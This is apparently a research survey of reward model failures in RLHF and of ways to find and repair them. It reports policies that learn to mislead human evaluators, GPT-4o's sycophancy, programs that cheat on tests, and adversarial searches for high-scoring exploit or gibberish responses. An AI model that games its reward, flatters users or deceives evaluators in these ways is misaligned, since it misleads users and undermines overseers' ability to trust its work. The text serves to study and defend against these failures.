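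Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each question, with access to the passage. Ten programming students had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. The evaluators didn't know which policy had produced an answer, and they earned more for correct judgements. The last column covers only questions that both versions of the policy got wrong.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
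|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the share of correct answers barely changed. After the policy was trained with the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. Those judging programs spent slightly more time and wrote slightly more tests than before, so they hadn't become careless. The policy had become better at inventing or selecting evidence for its answers. Its programs became harder to read, and faulty ones often passed every test an evaluator wrote.

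Policies trained on actual correctness instead became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning in general. However, the experiment used small policies, strict time limits and questions that were hard to check, so it doesn't show how often current systems mislead people who have more time or better tools.

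### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update, which included a reward based on users' clicks, is an example from a widely used product. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this reward was one of several changes, including ones to memory and the use of fresh data, and each had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes caused the sycophancy in combination. The model flattered users, but it also encouraged their anger and urged impulsive actions.

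OpenAI's offline tests covered subjects such as mathematics, coding and general chat. The safety tests that could block a release focused mainly on direct harm by malicious users. Neither set measured sycophancy. In the trial with a small group of users, OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between two responses, and patterns of use.

The trial used prompts from real users, so unfamiliar prompts can't explain why it missed the problem. Its measure of success included thumbs-up clicks, the same kind of feedback that had helped to train the model. A user who enjoys being told to quit a job may click thumbs-up that evening and regret quitting a month later. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes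 over time.

OpenAI's expert testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI released the update because trial users responded favourably, and later called this the wrong decision. It has since said that it will test for sycophancy before release and let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good. OpenAI's account contains no figures from the tests, so outsiders can't tell how strong the conflicting evidence was.

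### Why more prompts cannot correct a shared error

A prompt search reports an error when the reward model and the judge rank two responses differently. If both always prefer the padded reply, the search will miss this error however many prompts it tries. Disagreement within an ensemble has the same limit. Afrin and Shihab prove that an ensemble's scores alone can't distinguish an error common to all members from a real difference in quality. Three reward models that all overrate padding can give the same scores as three accurate ones would if padding did make replies better.

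Prompts can help expose faults in a reward model if they make the judge's task easier. A judge may accept an invented statistic about an obscure town but spot one about their own. A generator could therefore favour prompts with answers that are easy to check, and a developer could use them to see whether the reward model scores confident falsehoods above accurate answers. The developer would have to assume that any fault found this way also occurs on harder prompts.

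Better judging addresses the problem more directly. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, three to five people without time limits supplied the correct answers to the reading questions. The programming dataset averaged 34 tests per problem, while evaluators in the pilot wrote 2.4. More time and more thorough tests can catch errors that a quick judgement misses, but they make every label more expensive. An expert's time is probably best spent on a small set of prompts selected by a cheaper method, plus some random prompts in case that method misses a whole class of errors.

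Models can also help the judges by breaking a task into parts, generating tests, writing critiques, or debating another model. Wen and colleagues, who list these four methods, noted in 2024 that most work on them had not tested them on subtle, misleading errors. A critic model won't flag a statistic the policy invented if it has learned the same falsehood. Running code provides a check that doesn't depend on how convincing the code looks.

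Two independent sources of evidence can also reveal the size of an error that reward models share. Suppose the shared error has variance 1 and each source's own error has variance 0.5. Measured against one source, the shared error appears to have variance 1.5. Afrin and Shihab show that the covariance between the errors measured against the two sources is 1, the correct value, provided the sources' own errors are unrelated to each other and to the reward models' errors. A human expert and an automatic checker are more likely to meet this condition than two similar language models. The estimate also needs a lot of data. In a test on school mathematics, 80 pairs of answers were too few to give a useful bound on the error, and they calculate that adequate precision would take about 100,000 pairs.

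## Finding and repairing reward model errors through responses

Unlike prompt generators, most methods that attack a reward model directly keep the prompts fixed and search for bad responses with high scores. High-scoring responses are easy to find because reinforcement learning already produces them, but showing that a response is bad is harder. Instead of paying for human labels, researchers have, for example, judged responses with a second reward model or used responses whose quality they think they know in advance. Some then retrain the reward model on the errors they find, while others leave it unchanged and correct its scores during policy training.

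### A second reward model as evidence

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, look for responses on which two reward models disagree. Their method, Adv-RM, uses reinforcement learning to train an attacker, a policy whose only purpose is to find such responses. For each response, the attacker earns

r₁(x, y) − λ · r₂(x, y),

where r₁ is the target reward model and r₂ is the second one. It earns this only if r₁ scores the response above its average for ordinary responses to the same prompt. Otherwise it earns much less. The team tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for λ, so the attacker mainly looks for responses that r₂ scores very low and r₁ still scores above average. A filter then keeps only the responses with unusually large disagreement.

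The first test of Adv-RM used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward and two 8-billion-parameter proxies that differed only in the order of their training data. An attack succeeded if the target model scored the response above average and the gold model scored it at least 1.96 standard deviations below average. On held-out prompts, every Adv-RM attack succeeded. Ordinary over-optimisation, in which a policy was trained for three times the best number of steps, produced successful attacks only 1.3% of the time. Many of that policy's responses were good answers with quirks such as too much formatting.

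The large λ matters because two reward models can also disagree about how highly to score a good response. With equal weights, the success rate on training prompts fell from 93% to 16%. The size of the disagreement matters too. Disagreement was almost uncorrelated with the gold reward among ordinary responses (−0.05), but the correlation was −0.70 among the attacker's responses. Bukharin and colleagues conclude that disagreement is useful for finding extreme errors, but that penalising it throughout policy training may mostly add noise.

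They also attacked three leading reward models of the time, with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters. Human judges confirmed 100%, 83% and 79% of the attacks, compared with 18 to 24% for an over-optimised policy. Each reward model had a different weakness. The smallest gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, the middle one to long responses with gibberish in the middle, and the largest to text without punctuation. Llama 405B, acting as a judge, confirmed only 24% of the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter model, so a developer relying on it would have missed most of them.

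To repair the reward model, the team pairs each adversarial response with an ordinary response that scored above average, and labels the ordinary one as preferred. It adds about 1,000 such pairs to the original comparisons, trains a new reward model from scratch and attacks that model. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the resulting policy worse, perhaps because the adversarial responses were too similar to one another.

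In the experiments with a gold reward model, the repair raised the best gold reward only slightly but largely prevented the later decline. A second set of experiments used 8-billion-parameter reward models trained on real preference data, and evaluated the policies with two language models and a larger reward model. With the repaired reward model, the policy kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with the ordinary one. The whole procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF.

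Adv-RM relies on ensemble disagreement, so it can't find errors that both reward models make, and its objective even steers the attacker away from them. Suppose λ is 10. If both models give a padded reply a score of 2, the attacker's reward is 2 − (10 × 2) = −18. If a garbled reply scores 1 with the target model and −2 with the second, the reward is 1 − (10 × −2) = 21. Repeated rounds would remove the garbled replies but not the preference for padding.

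### Responses of a known kind

A developer does not need a second reward model if the way a response was generated already indicates whether it is good. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) use two policies for this. One learns from human preferences and presumably writes good responses, while the other learns from the same preferences with the labels reversed and presumably writes bad ones.

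The REFORM method then uses the reward model to guide each policy towards responses that the reward model scores wrongly. At each step, it takes the policy's five most likely next tokens. For a good response it picks the token that lowers the score the most, and for a bad response the token that raises it the most, adjusting for fluency in both cases. A good response counts as an error if it scores below the rejected response from the original comparison, and a bad one if it scores above the preferred response. REFORM can therefore find underrated responses, which Adv-RM does not look for.

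Pathmanathan and Huang tested it with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral reward model on two safety datasets, Anthropic's Helpful–Harmless data and BeaverTails. They attacked only the 5% of comparisons with the lowest loss, which they believe influence the reward model most. The new pairs enlarged each dataset by 10%. RRM, a competing method that adds pairs containing responses taken from other prompts, used eight times the original data.

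The team then altered test responses by padding them or by capitalising, repeating or misspelling the harmful words. On average, the retrained reward model lost less accuracy from these changes than the original or RRM did, though capitalisation was a partial exception. Some of the generated training examples already contained stray capitals or padding, so the test was fairly close to the training data.

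On unaltered text, accuracy fell slightly, from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other, or about three and nine pairs out of 512. Fine-tuning the existing reward model on the new pairs alone takes less compute, but it lowered accuracy on BeaverTails to 51.5%, which is close to guessing. Small sets of corrections evidently need to be mixed with the original comparisons.

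Policies trained with the repaired reward model were slightly less harmful, according to Gemini, and about as fluent as before. But the team stopped PPO early, so the experiment doesn't show whether the repair delays over-optimisation.

The assumption about the two policies can also fail. In one example, a user asks what to put in someone's shampoo as a prank. People preferred a response suggesting glitter to one suggesting cat litter and crushed vitamins. REFORM produced a garbled, misspelled refusal and counted it as a good response that the reward model had underrated. Training on this pair teaches the reward model to score a garbled refusal above a readable answer, a ranking some users would disagree with. Pathmanathan and Huang argue that a policy kept close to its starting point won't write garbled text. They also suggest having people label the generated responses.

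### Recurring biases from small edits

A repair might carry over to more responses if developers knew which features the reward model was rewarding. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a language model, the explainer, to identify these features. It reads a prompt and two responses and suggests what made one score higher, such as formal wording. A second model then adds that feature to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. The explanation passes if adding the feature raises the score and removing it lowers the score. The team then trains the explainer further, using passing explanations as preferred examples and failing ones as rejected examples.

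This extra training helped, but many explanations still failed. For one reward model, it raised the share of a 4-billion-parameter explainer's explanations that passed in both directions from 32% to 48%. GPT-4o's share was 36%.

The team extracted six suspected biases from 50 response pairs scored by a Mistral reward model. The reward model gave higher scores to padding, polished language, repetition of the user's own details, extra topics, assertive wording and stated degrees of uncertainty. The edits show that a feature affects the score, but not that rewarding it is a mistake. For example, a stated degree of uncertainty is useful if the evidence supports it, but misleading if the model that wrote the response invented it. He and colleagues used a language model to select the features that seemed unrelated to quality.

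To repair a reward model, they take a human comparison, leave the preferred response unchanged and add one of the biases to the rejected response. They discard pairs where the edit failed or the preferred response is no longer better, then fine-tune the reward model on the rest. The table gives accuracy before repair, after fine-tuning on an equal amount of ordinary preference data, and after the targeted repair. The first two benchmarks test for bias and the third tests general ability.

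| Reward model | RewardHackBench | JudgeBiasBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX, Llama 3 | 70.2 / 74.8 / 77.8% | 62.6 / 65.1 / 70.4% | 58.6 / 59.4 / 60.3% |
| RM-Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 70.2 / 76.2 / 78.7% | 69.0 / 70.1 / 74.5% | 63.5 / 61.6 / 62.2% |
| Skywork V2, 1.7 billion parameters | 76.9 / 77.6 / 78.0% | 75.8 / 76.4 / 76.6% | 70.7 / 71.5 / 70.3% |

Leaving out the middle figures would make the repair look more effective than it was. On RewardHackBench, ordinary data produced 60 to 71% of the improvement, so most of the improvement did not depend on knowing the biases. On JudgeBiasBench, ordinary data produced a third or less of the improvement for the first two reward models. The newest reward model, which started with the best scores, improved little with either kind of data.

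Benchmarks also contain fixed responses, whereas a policy in training keeps producing new ones. A reward model that no longer overrates padding will do better on a benchmark with padded answers, even if a policy could still exploit a different error in it.

### A detector that reduces the reward

Other methods leave the reward model as it is and correct its scores while the policy trains. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, train an attacker together with a detector. The detector is a small network that takes the reward model's internal representation of a response as input and estimates the probability that the response deserves its high score. The attacker gets more reward for high-scoring responses that the detector accepts, so it has to keep finding exploits the detector doesn't recognise.

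The detector is trained with responses that people preferred as good examples. Its bad examples are attacker responses that score higher than the preferred response to the same prompt, particularly if their internal representation differs from the rejected response's in an unusual direction. Some of these labels may be wrong, because a response can outscore the preferred one when it is actually better. But the final policies did about equally well when the team chose the bad examples with a task-specific measure of exploitation instead.

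When a new policy trains, its reward is

r(x, y) · A^γ,

with γ set to 2 or 3. In a test on 500 good responses and 500 exploits with similar reward model scores, the average value of A was 0.89 for the good responses and 0.21 for the exploits. With γ = 2, a good response with the average value keeps 79% of its reward and an exploit keeps 4%.

The experiments covered flattery, long answers and programs that cheat on their tests. Flattery here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, and two other models gave similar results. For the fourth row, the team retrained the reward model on the attacker's responses without using the detector.

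| Training | Flattery | Helpfulness | Answer length in tokens | Cheating programs | Programs correct on hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| PPO after Adv-RM | 47.6% | 72.8 | 198 | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| PPO after retraining on the attacks | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| PPO with the detector | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

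The detector reduced each exploit more than any other method did and kept nearly all of the gain in helpfulness. Beigi and colleagues argue that it outperformed retraining because a policy can eventually find a way around a one-time repair, whereas the detector works throughout training. But the detector is also fixed while the policy trains, and the policy can increase its reward by raising A. The comparison shows that the detector made better use of the attacker's responses than retraining did, but it doesn't show whether a policy could get around the detector in a longer run.

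Multiplying the reward has another drawback, because comparisons leave the constant c(x) undetermined. Suppose an exploit scores 3 and a good response scores 2. With the average values of A and γ = 2, their rewards become 0.13 and 1.58, as intended. If the same reward model's scores were 5 points lower on this prompt, the exploit would score −2 and the good response −3. Their rewards would then be −0.09 and −2.38, and training would favour the exploit. Beigi and colleagues report average scores near 0.9 for both groups, so negative rewards do not arise for their high-scoring examples. A developer using another reward model would need to check for negative scores.

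### Transfer between kinds of exploit

Beigi and colleagues also found that training an attacker on one exploit can make it more likely to use another. An attacker trained only to cheat on programming tests gave in to users' objections 58.7% of the time, compared with 36.2% before training. An attacker trained only on flattery cheated in 28.3% of programs, up from 4.2%.

The defence also transferred, though less evenly. Each row of the next table shows a policy trained with a detector that had been exposed only to the exploits named on the left.

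| Detector trained on | Flattery | Answer length in tokens | Cheating programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 72.4% | 347 | 61.3% |
| Flattery | 38.4% | 178 | 48.2% |
| Long answers | 42.1% | 162 | 51.6% |
| Cheating programs | 54.8% | 246 | 19.6% |
| All three | 39.2% | 165 | 21.4% |

A detector trained on flattery worked almost as well against long answers as one trained on long answers, but it was much less effective against cheating programs. It could barely recognise them, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.58, where guessing gives 0.50. Cheating still fell, which may be partly because a detector that lowers all rewards makes the KL penalty relatively stronger, so the policy changes less and learns less of everything, including how to cheat.

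This transfer is encouraging for repairs that target a few exploits, provided those exploits resemble the ones a policy will find later. A developer can't know in advance whether they will, and the results for programs show how much protection may be lost when the exploits differ.

### Penalties that change with the policy

A defence can also keep changing as the policy learns. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, do this with written criteria. Every five training steps, their system, Dynalize, shows a large language model 32 recent responses, their scores and whether each one scored above average for its prompt. The model looks for undesirable habits in the high-scoring responses and can add one new penalty to a list. A smaller model then checks every response against the whole list, and the reward becomes

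r(x, y) − 0.5 · (number of penalties the response triggers).

The system removes a penalty from the list when none of the sampled responses triggers it. The constant c(x) cancels because the system subtracts penalties and compares each response only with others to the same prompt.

The team trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model for 200 steps on each of two tasks. In the counselling task, the model replied to patients, and the reward model had learned from clinical psychologists' preferences. In the other task, the model wrote short stories, and the reward model had learned from readers' preferences. Separate benchmarks served as the gold reward.

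| Task and reward | Best benchmark score | Benchmark score at step 200 | Late reward model score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Stories, reward model alone | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Stories, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

With penalties, the reward model's score was lower and the benchmark score higher, both at its peak and at the end. The benchmark score still fell a little after its peak, so the penalties reduced over-optimisation without clearly eliminating it. (Some fall is likely by chance, because the peak is the best of several noisy measurements.)

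Without penalties, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%, and by the end nearly every story contained the word "galactic". Habits also spread to the model's private reasoning, which the reward model didn't score. In the story task, the share of reasoning texts that named the Reddit forum behind the prompts rose from 1% to 59%.

A search for ranking errors could easily miss such habits. A reply that begins with "Okay" may be good, and a person comparing two replies would have no reason to reject it. The problem appears only across many responses, but the reward model scores them one at a time. Baldo and colleagues also trained the counselling model on conversations with a simulated patient, so that the reward model's input included up to three of the counselling model's earlier replies. The benchmark score still rose and then fell, even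 though the reward model could now have detected the repetition.

The penalties require a language model to check every response, and a habit can spread until the system detects it. The share of replies beginning with "Okay" grew just as fast with Dynalize until a specific penalty stopped it. In counselling, the largest gain was 1.14 points, on the part of the benchmark that measures natural, unformulaic language, while clinical accuracy rose by only 0.19 points. The system may be much better at detecting visible habits than poor advice.

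### Nonsense text with high scores

Reward models can also give high scores to text that nobody would mistake for an answer. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) searched for high-scoring nonsense, guided only by the reward model's scores. One target was an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model that ranked first on *RewardBench 2*. GPT-5's answers averaged 17.5, while nonsense from two versions of the search averaged 33.6 and 43.8. In the more successful version, all 800 nonsense responses outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. The search had found rare patterns that the reward model greatly overrates, an example of extremal failure. The model doesn't overrate nonsense in general, since random text averaged −3.4.

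Such text matters much less when a KL penalty keeps the policy near ordinary language. If a nonsense response has 1,000 tokens and the original policy gives each a probability of one in ten thousand, the natural logarithm of the response's probability is about −9,200. In the exact solution of the training objective, the response's 26-point lead over a good answer adds 26/β to this logarithm. With β = 0.1, that adds only 260, and the response remains practically impossible. It would become common only if β fell below about 0.003. Zhang and colleagues ran their search without a KL penalty.

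The same penalty does little to prevent ordinary exploits. If a policy begins 1% of its replies with "Okay" and training raises this to 60%, the KL divergence grows by only about 2.1. At β = 0.1, this lowers the reward by 0.21 points, so a slight preference for such replies in the reward model would be enough to outweigh the penalty.

Nonsense is a more realistic problem when training has no penalty, or when each round measures the penalty from the latest policy, as in GPO. It also matters if a developer uses the reward model to rank text from outsiders, who don't have to stay near ordinary language. Repairing these errors would make a reward model safer for such uses, but might not make it a better guide for a policy that writes normal prose.

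### Repaired faults and new ones

The methods use such different tests that it is hard to judge whether their repairs generalise. Adv-RM and Dynalize provide the most direct evidence because each trained policies long enough for quality to peak and then decline.

| Method | What it searches | Evidence that a response is bad | What it changes | Main test of the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adv-RM | Responses from a trained attacker | Low score from a second reward model | Reward model | Long policy training |
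| REFORM | Next tokens from two policies | Which policy wrote the response | Reward model | Altered text, short policy training |
| RewardExplainer | Features that raise the score | Small edits to rejected responses | Reward model | Benchmarks |
| Adversarial Reward Auditing | Responses from a trained attacker | Excess score and internal representation | Reward during training | Rates of three known exploits |
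| Dynalize | High-scoring responses from the policy in training | A language model's judgement of repeated habits | Reward during training | Long policy training |

Adv-RM gives the best evidence that a repair can generalise. The attacker looked for responses on which two reward models disagreed. The policy trained after the repair only maximised its reward score, but it still took much longer to over-optimise. The repair had therefore corrected more than the errors in the 1,000 added pairs. However, Bukharin and colleagues found that attacks on one reward model seldom worked on another, so a developer probably can't repair a new reward model with errors found in an old one.

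Baldo and colleagues tested whether a policy would instead find new exploits. They used the habits Dynalize had found in the counselling task to build about 15,000 new comparisons, added them to the original 30,000 and retrained the reward model. Its accuracy on test comparisons barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%. When they trained a new policy on the retrained reward model, the benchmark score again rose and then fell while the reward model's score kept rising. Dynalize found mostly different habits in the new policy, so the retraining had changed what the policy exploited without preventing over-optimisation.

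The result doesn't prove that retraining is futile, partly because of how the team chose the new comparisons. Each preferred response had to trigger no penalty and score in the top quarter under the old reward model. The second condition could preserve errors that the penalties didn't yet cover. Suppose one such error was to overrate replies that end by offering two options. Those replies would be more common among the preferred responses, and the new reward model could learn to favour them even more. Human labels on the same responses would have been a stronger repair.

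Repairs can reduce how much a policy gains from exploits even when new ones appear. Policies often combine several exploits. Without penalties, the average counselling reply at the end of training showed more than four of the habits that Dynalize had listed. Suppose three habits raise the score by 2, 1 and 0.5 points without improving the answer. If a policy can use all three at once, removing the largest reduces the unearned score from 3.5 to 1.5. If only one habit fits in a reply, the policy switches to the next one, and the unearned score falls from 2 to 1. Repairs would achieve little only if the remaining exploits raised the score nearly as much as the old ones.

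The choice of test affects how well a repair appears to generalise. Beigi and colleagues measured the same exploits that their attacker had looked for, and found that retraining on the attacker's responses removed 73% of the increase in flattery and 46% of the increase in cheating programs. Baldo and colleagues measured overall quality, so any new exploit that harmed it could lower the score. A developer who tracks only known exploits could conclude that a repair has worked while the policy learns a different one.

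Evidence from long policy training suggests that repairs work better when developers keep renewing them, either by attacking each new reward model, as Adv-RM does, or by updating the penalties as the policy changes. But the prompts in these experiments came from existing datasets, mostly for a single task. If a dataset contains no one-word questions, a search over responses can't reveal that the reward model overrates padding in answers to them.

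## Evolving prompts against the reward model

A prompt generator could supply the missing one-word questions. GPO and eva generate prompts that are hard for the policy, but a generator could instead look for prompts where the reward model misranks the policy's responses. A judge would then compare those responses, and the developer would retrain the reward model on the judge's choices.

For a prompt x, the search looks for a high value of

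error(x) = P([r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)] · [g(x, y₁) − g(x, y₂)] < 0),

where g is the gold reward and y₁ and y₂ are two responses from the current policy. The constant c(x) cancels in the first bracket. Nonsense that the policy never writes doesn't count, however highly the reward model would score it. Nobody can compute error(x) exactly, because that would take the gold reward of every response, so the search has to rely on cheap evidence first and expensive evidence later.

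### One round of the loop

1. The generator rewrites a sample of existing prompts, for example by adding a constraint or changing the subject.
2. The current policy gives several responses to each new prompt, and the reward model scores them.
3. An outside signal, such as a stronger model's verdict, flags pairs that the reward model may have ranked wrongly.
4. A trusted judge, ideally a person with enough time, compares the responses in the flagged pairs and in a few random pairs.
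5. The developer adds these comparisons to the old ones and retrains the reward model.
6. The policy trains on the new scores. Prompts with confirmed errors become the starting points for the next round.

Suppose the dataset contains the question "What is the capital of Peru?" and the generator adds "Answer in one word." The policy answers "Lima" half the time and writes a paragraph the other half. The reward model prefers the paragraph, a stronger language model prefers "Lima", and a person agrees with the stronger model. Retraining the reward model on enough comparisons like this one might teach it to prefer short answers when a prompt asks for them. The generator could then try other requests for brevity, such as "yes or no?".

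### The nearest systems

Nobody seems to have published a system that runs all six steps with a separate preference model and new human labels, though companies may use one privately. The closest is probably RRI, which Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*. RRI's reward comes from rubrics. For each task, a language model writes a clinical request and a list of weighted criteria for grading the answers.

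Before the policy trains on a task, an adversary reads the rubric and writes an exploit, an answer that meets as many criteria as possible while being as useless as possible. The same model also writes an honest answer without seeing the rubric. If the honest answer doesn't score at least 0.20 higher than the exploit, the system revises the task and adds criteria, each of which must reward something found only in the honest answer or penalise something found only in the exploit. The system keeps a revision only if a new attack does worse against it, and it stops after two attempts. It also uses the exploits to rewrite the instructions for generating later tasks and rubrics.

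By this test, nearly 99% of the generated tasks had exploitable rubrics. Of the 12,147 exploits the team classified, about a third contained wrong content that no criterion penalised, and another third depended on a loosely worded criterion. For example, an answer can satisfy "mentions the dosage" without giving the correct dose.

On HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 tasks written by physicians, a 9-billion-parameter policy trained with RRI scored 10.9 points higher than one trained on tasks and rubrics from a generator with fixed instructions. The adversary contributed 2.7 of those points, compared with a version that improved its tasks and rubrics during training without it. Training raised a 27-billion-parameter policy's score by 14.2 points with RRI and by 1.8 points with the fixed generator.

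RRI assumes that the honest answer is better than the exploit. This is usually a safe assumption when the adversary is instructed to be useless, but the honest answer can still contain mistakes. If it recommends an outdated treatment that the exploit leaves out, a new criterion could reward that treatment. Each repair also applies to a single task, although the revised instructions carry some of it over to later tasks. Retraining a preference model can change its scores on every prompt, which could spread a correction much further but could also spread damage.

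Wang and colleagues' adversarial preference learning can also search for ranking errors, but it applies the original human choices to the rewritten prompts instead of collecting new ones.

### Retraining in rounds

The evidence for steps 4 to 6 is better when the prompts stay fixed. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of labelling, reward model training and PPO. In each round, a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions. The proxies had 70 or 160 million parameters and the policy had 410 million. Most results are averages over eight runs.

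In the first round, the gold reward collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200 and ended below its starting point. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergence. Training the reward model on the comparisons from all four rounds worked best. Training it on only the latest 1,000 also prevented the collapse. That reward model had no more labels than the first one, so labelling newer responses seems to help even without adding more labels. The gains levelled off after three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

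The results also suggest a change to step 6. Restarting from the initial policy in every round was the most reliable choice. When each round continued from the previous policy, the policy over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered, with an average gold reward no higher than zero in the third and fourth. Starting partway between the old and new policies gave steady improvement on average, but the worst runs still failed to recover. Restarting takes more training, because each round must repeat what the previous one achieved.

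Some methods need no new preference labels. MetaRM, by Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024), adapts the reward model to the current policy using only the original comparisons. The team found that a reward model's scores for different responses to the same prompt moved closer together as the policy trained. Before each update, MetaRM temporarily adjusts the reward model to spread out its scores for the current policy's responses. It then computes the ordinary loss with the adjusted parameters, which gives more weight to comparisons that help separate those responses.

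Over four rounds with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 policy, human judges preferred the trained policy's helpful-dialogue responses to those of the initial policy 44%, 65%, 69% and 65% of the time. The harmlessness results also peaked in the third round, and the summarisation results in the fourth of five. A wider spread of scores is not necessarily more accurate, since the scores on the one-word question are already 2.5 points apart but in the wrong order.

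### When retraining fails

Retraining can also go wrong because the policy produces the responses on which the next reward model trains. Makar-Limanov, Prakash and colleagues (2024), in *STA-RLHF*, treat this as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The policy is the leader and the reward model is the follower. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, say that STA-RLHF solves the game with heuristic nested gradients. They instead derive the reward that a policy should maximise if its objective includes its effect on the next reward model:

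r̃(x, y) = r(x, y) + s(x, y).

The term s(x, y) is the rate at which the average score of the policy's responses would change as response y got more weight in the reward model's training data. Training the reward model on a response it overrates usually lowers the scores of that response and similar ones, so s is negative and discourages the policy from producing it. Ordinary retraining leaves out s. According to Gauthier and colleagues, the policy can then exploit an error in the reward model and generate training data that reinforces the error. They call this alignment collapse.

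In their small simulations, this was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent true quality. In the earlier case of explanations with worked examples, the gold reward peaks at five examples, but a straight line fitted to answers with one or two keeps rising, so the policy adds too many. A line refitted to answers with nine or ten slopes steeply downwards, so the policy removes them all. If the developer fits the line to all four kinds of answer together, it still slopes slightly downwards, and the policy again ends with no examples. Adding correct labels does not help until the reward model can represent a peak.

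Computing s exactly requires the gold reward and is impractical for a large model, but s can be estimated from the last retraining. If retraining cut a response's lead over a reference response from 2.0 to 1.4, the method treats the lead as still too high and lowers the response's score further. Gauthier and colleagues tested this estimate and a version that queried the gold judge about each candidate response, using a 1-billion-parameter Llama policy and another 1-billion-parameter model as the gold judge. On 817 questions, a separate judge preferred the version with access to the gold judge over ordinary retraining by 440 to 256, with 121 ties. The estimated version beat ordinary retraining by only 242 to 201, with 374 ties. The prompt distribution stayed fixed, so these results provide little evidence about evolving prompts.

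The table compares these systems with the full loop.

| System | Prompts | Evidence of an error | What training changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | Evolve towards high regret | None | Policy |
| Bukharin and colleagues | Fixed | A second reward model | Reward model and policy |
| Wolf and colleagues | Fixed | New labels on unselected pairs | Reward model and policy |
| Dai and colleagues | Evolve, partly in response to exploits | An honest answer, presumed better | Rubric for each task, and policy |
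| Full loop | Evolve towards ranking errors | Outside signal, then a trusted judge | Reward model and policy |

Researchers have tested versions of every step, but they have not tested the steps together to see whether new labels on prompts chosen to expose ranking errors improve a preference model more than the same number of labels on ordinary prompts.

### What 500 labels can find

Suppose the reward model misranks 2% of pairs and a developer can label only 500 pairs. Labelling a random sample would find about 10 errors. If 10% of the pairs flagged by the outside signal are misranked, labelling 500 flagged pairs would find about 50.

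A prompt generator could increase this further by making errors more common before applying the signal. A signal that flags half of all errors and about 9% of correctly ranked pairs has a precision of 10% when the error rate is 2%. If rewriting the prompts raised the error rate to 6%, precision would rise to about 26%, and 500 labels would find about 129 errors. This assumes the signal works as well on the new prompts as on the old ones, which may be optimistic.

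These figures also assume perfect labels. If each person chooses the better response 84% of the time, as estimated earlier from the agreement between InstructGPT contractors, many disagreements with the reward model will be labelling mistakes. The next table uses the original 2% error rate and 10% precision, and compares one label per pair with a majority vote of five.

| How the developer spends 500 labels | Pairs | Real errors among them | Labels or votes against the reward model | Of these, real errors |
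|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs, one label each | 500 | 10 | 87 | 8 |
| Flagged pairs, one label each | 500 | 50 | 114 | 42 |
| Random pairs, five labels each | 100 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Flagged pairs, five labels each | 100 | 10 | 13 | 10 |

With single labels, most disagreements are false alarms even among flagged pairs, so a developer who retrained only on the disagreements would use more wrong labels than right ones. Keeping all 500 comparisons avoids this, because most labels on correctly ranked pairs support the existing ranking. Majority votes are more reliable for each pair but reveal far fewer errors, so they are better for checking a suspected pattern than for finding new ones.

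The random pairs in step 4 also need some of the labels. At an error rate of 2%, a hundred pairs would contain only about two errors. That is too few to measure the rate precisely, but labelling the pairs might still reveal a common problem that the signal had missed.

### Unrealistic and ambiguous prompts

A generator rewarded for finding errors may start producing prompts that nobody would send, such as a request for a legal contract in which every word starts with the same letter. The reward model may well misrank the responses to such prompts, but correcting those errors does little for users. Ye and colleagues include a term in their general objective that can keep the generator close to the prompts the policy will eventually face. They treat the distribution of those prompts as unknown and use regret instead, but a company with a record of real requests could estimate it. A simple method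 is to discard generated prompts that a classifier can easily tell apart from real ones. However, a strict filter also removes rare but important requests, including those from people who deliberately send strange prompts.

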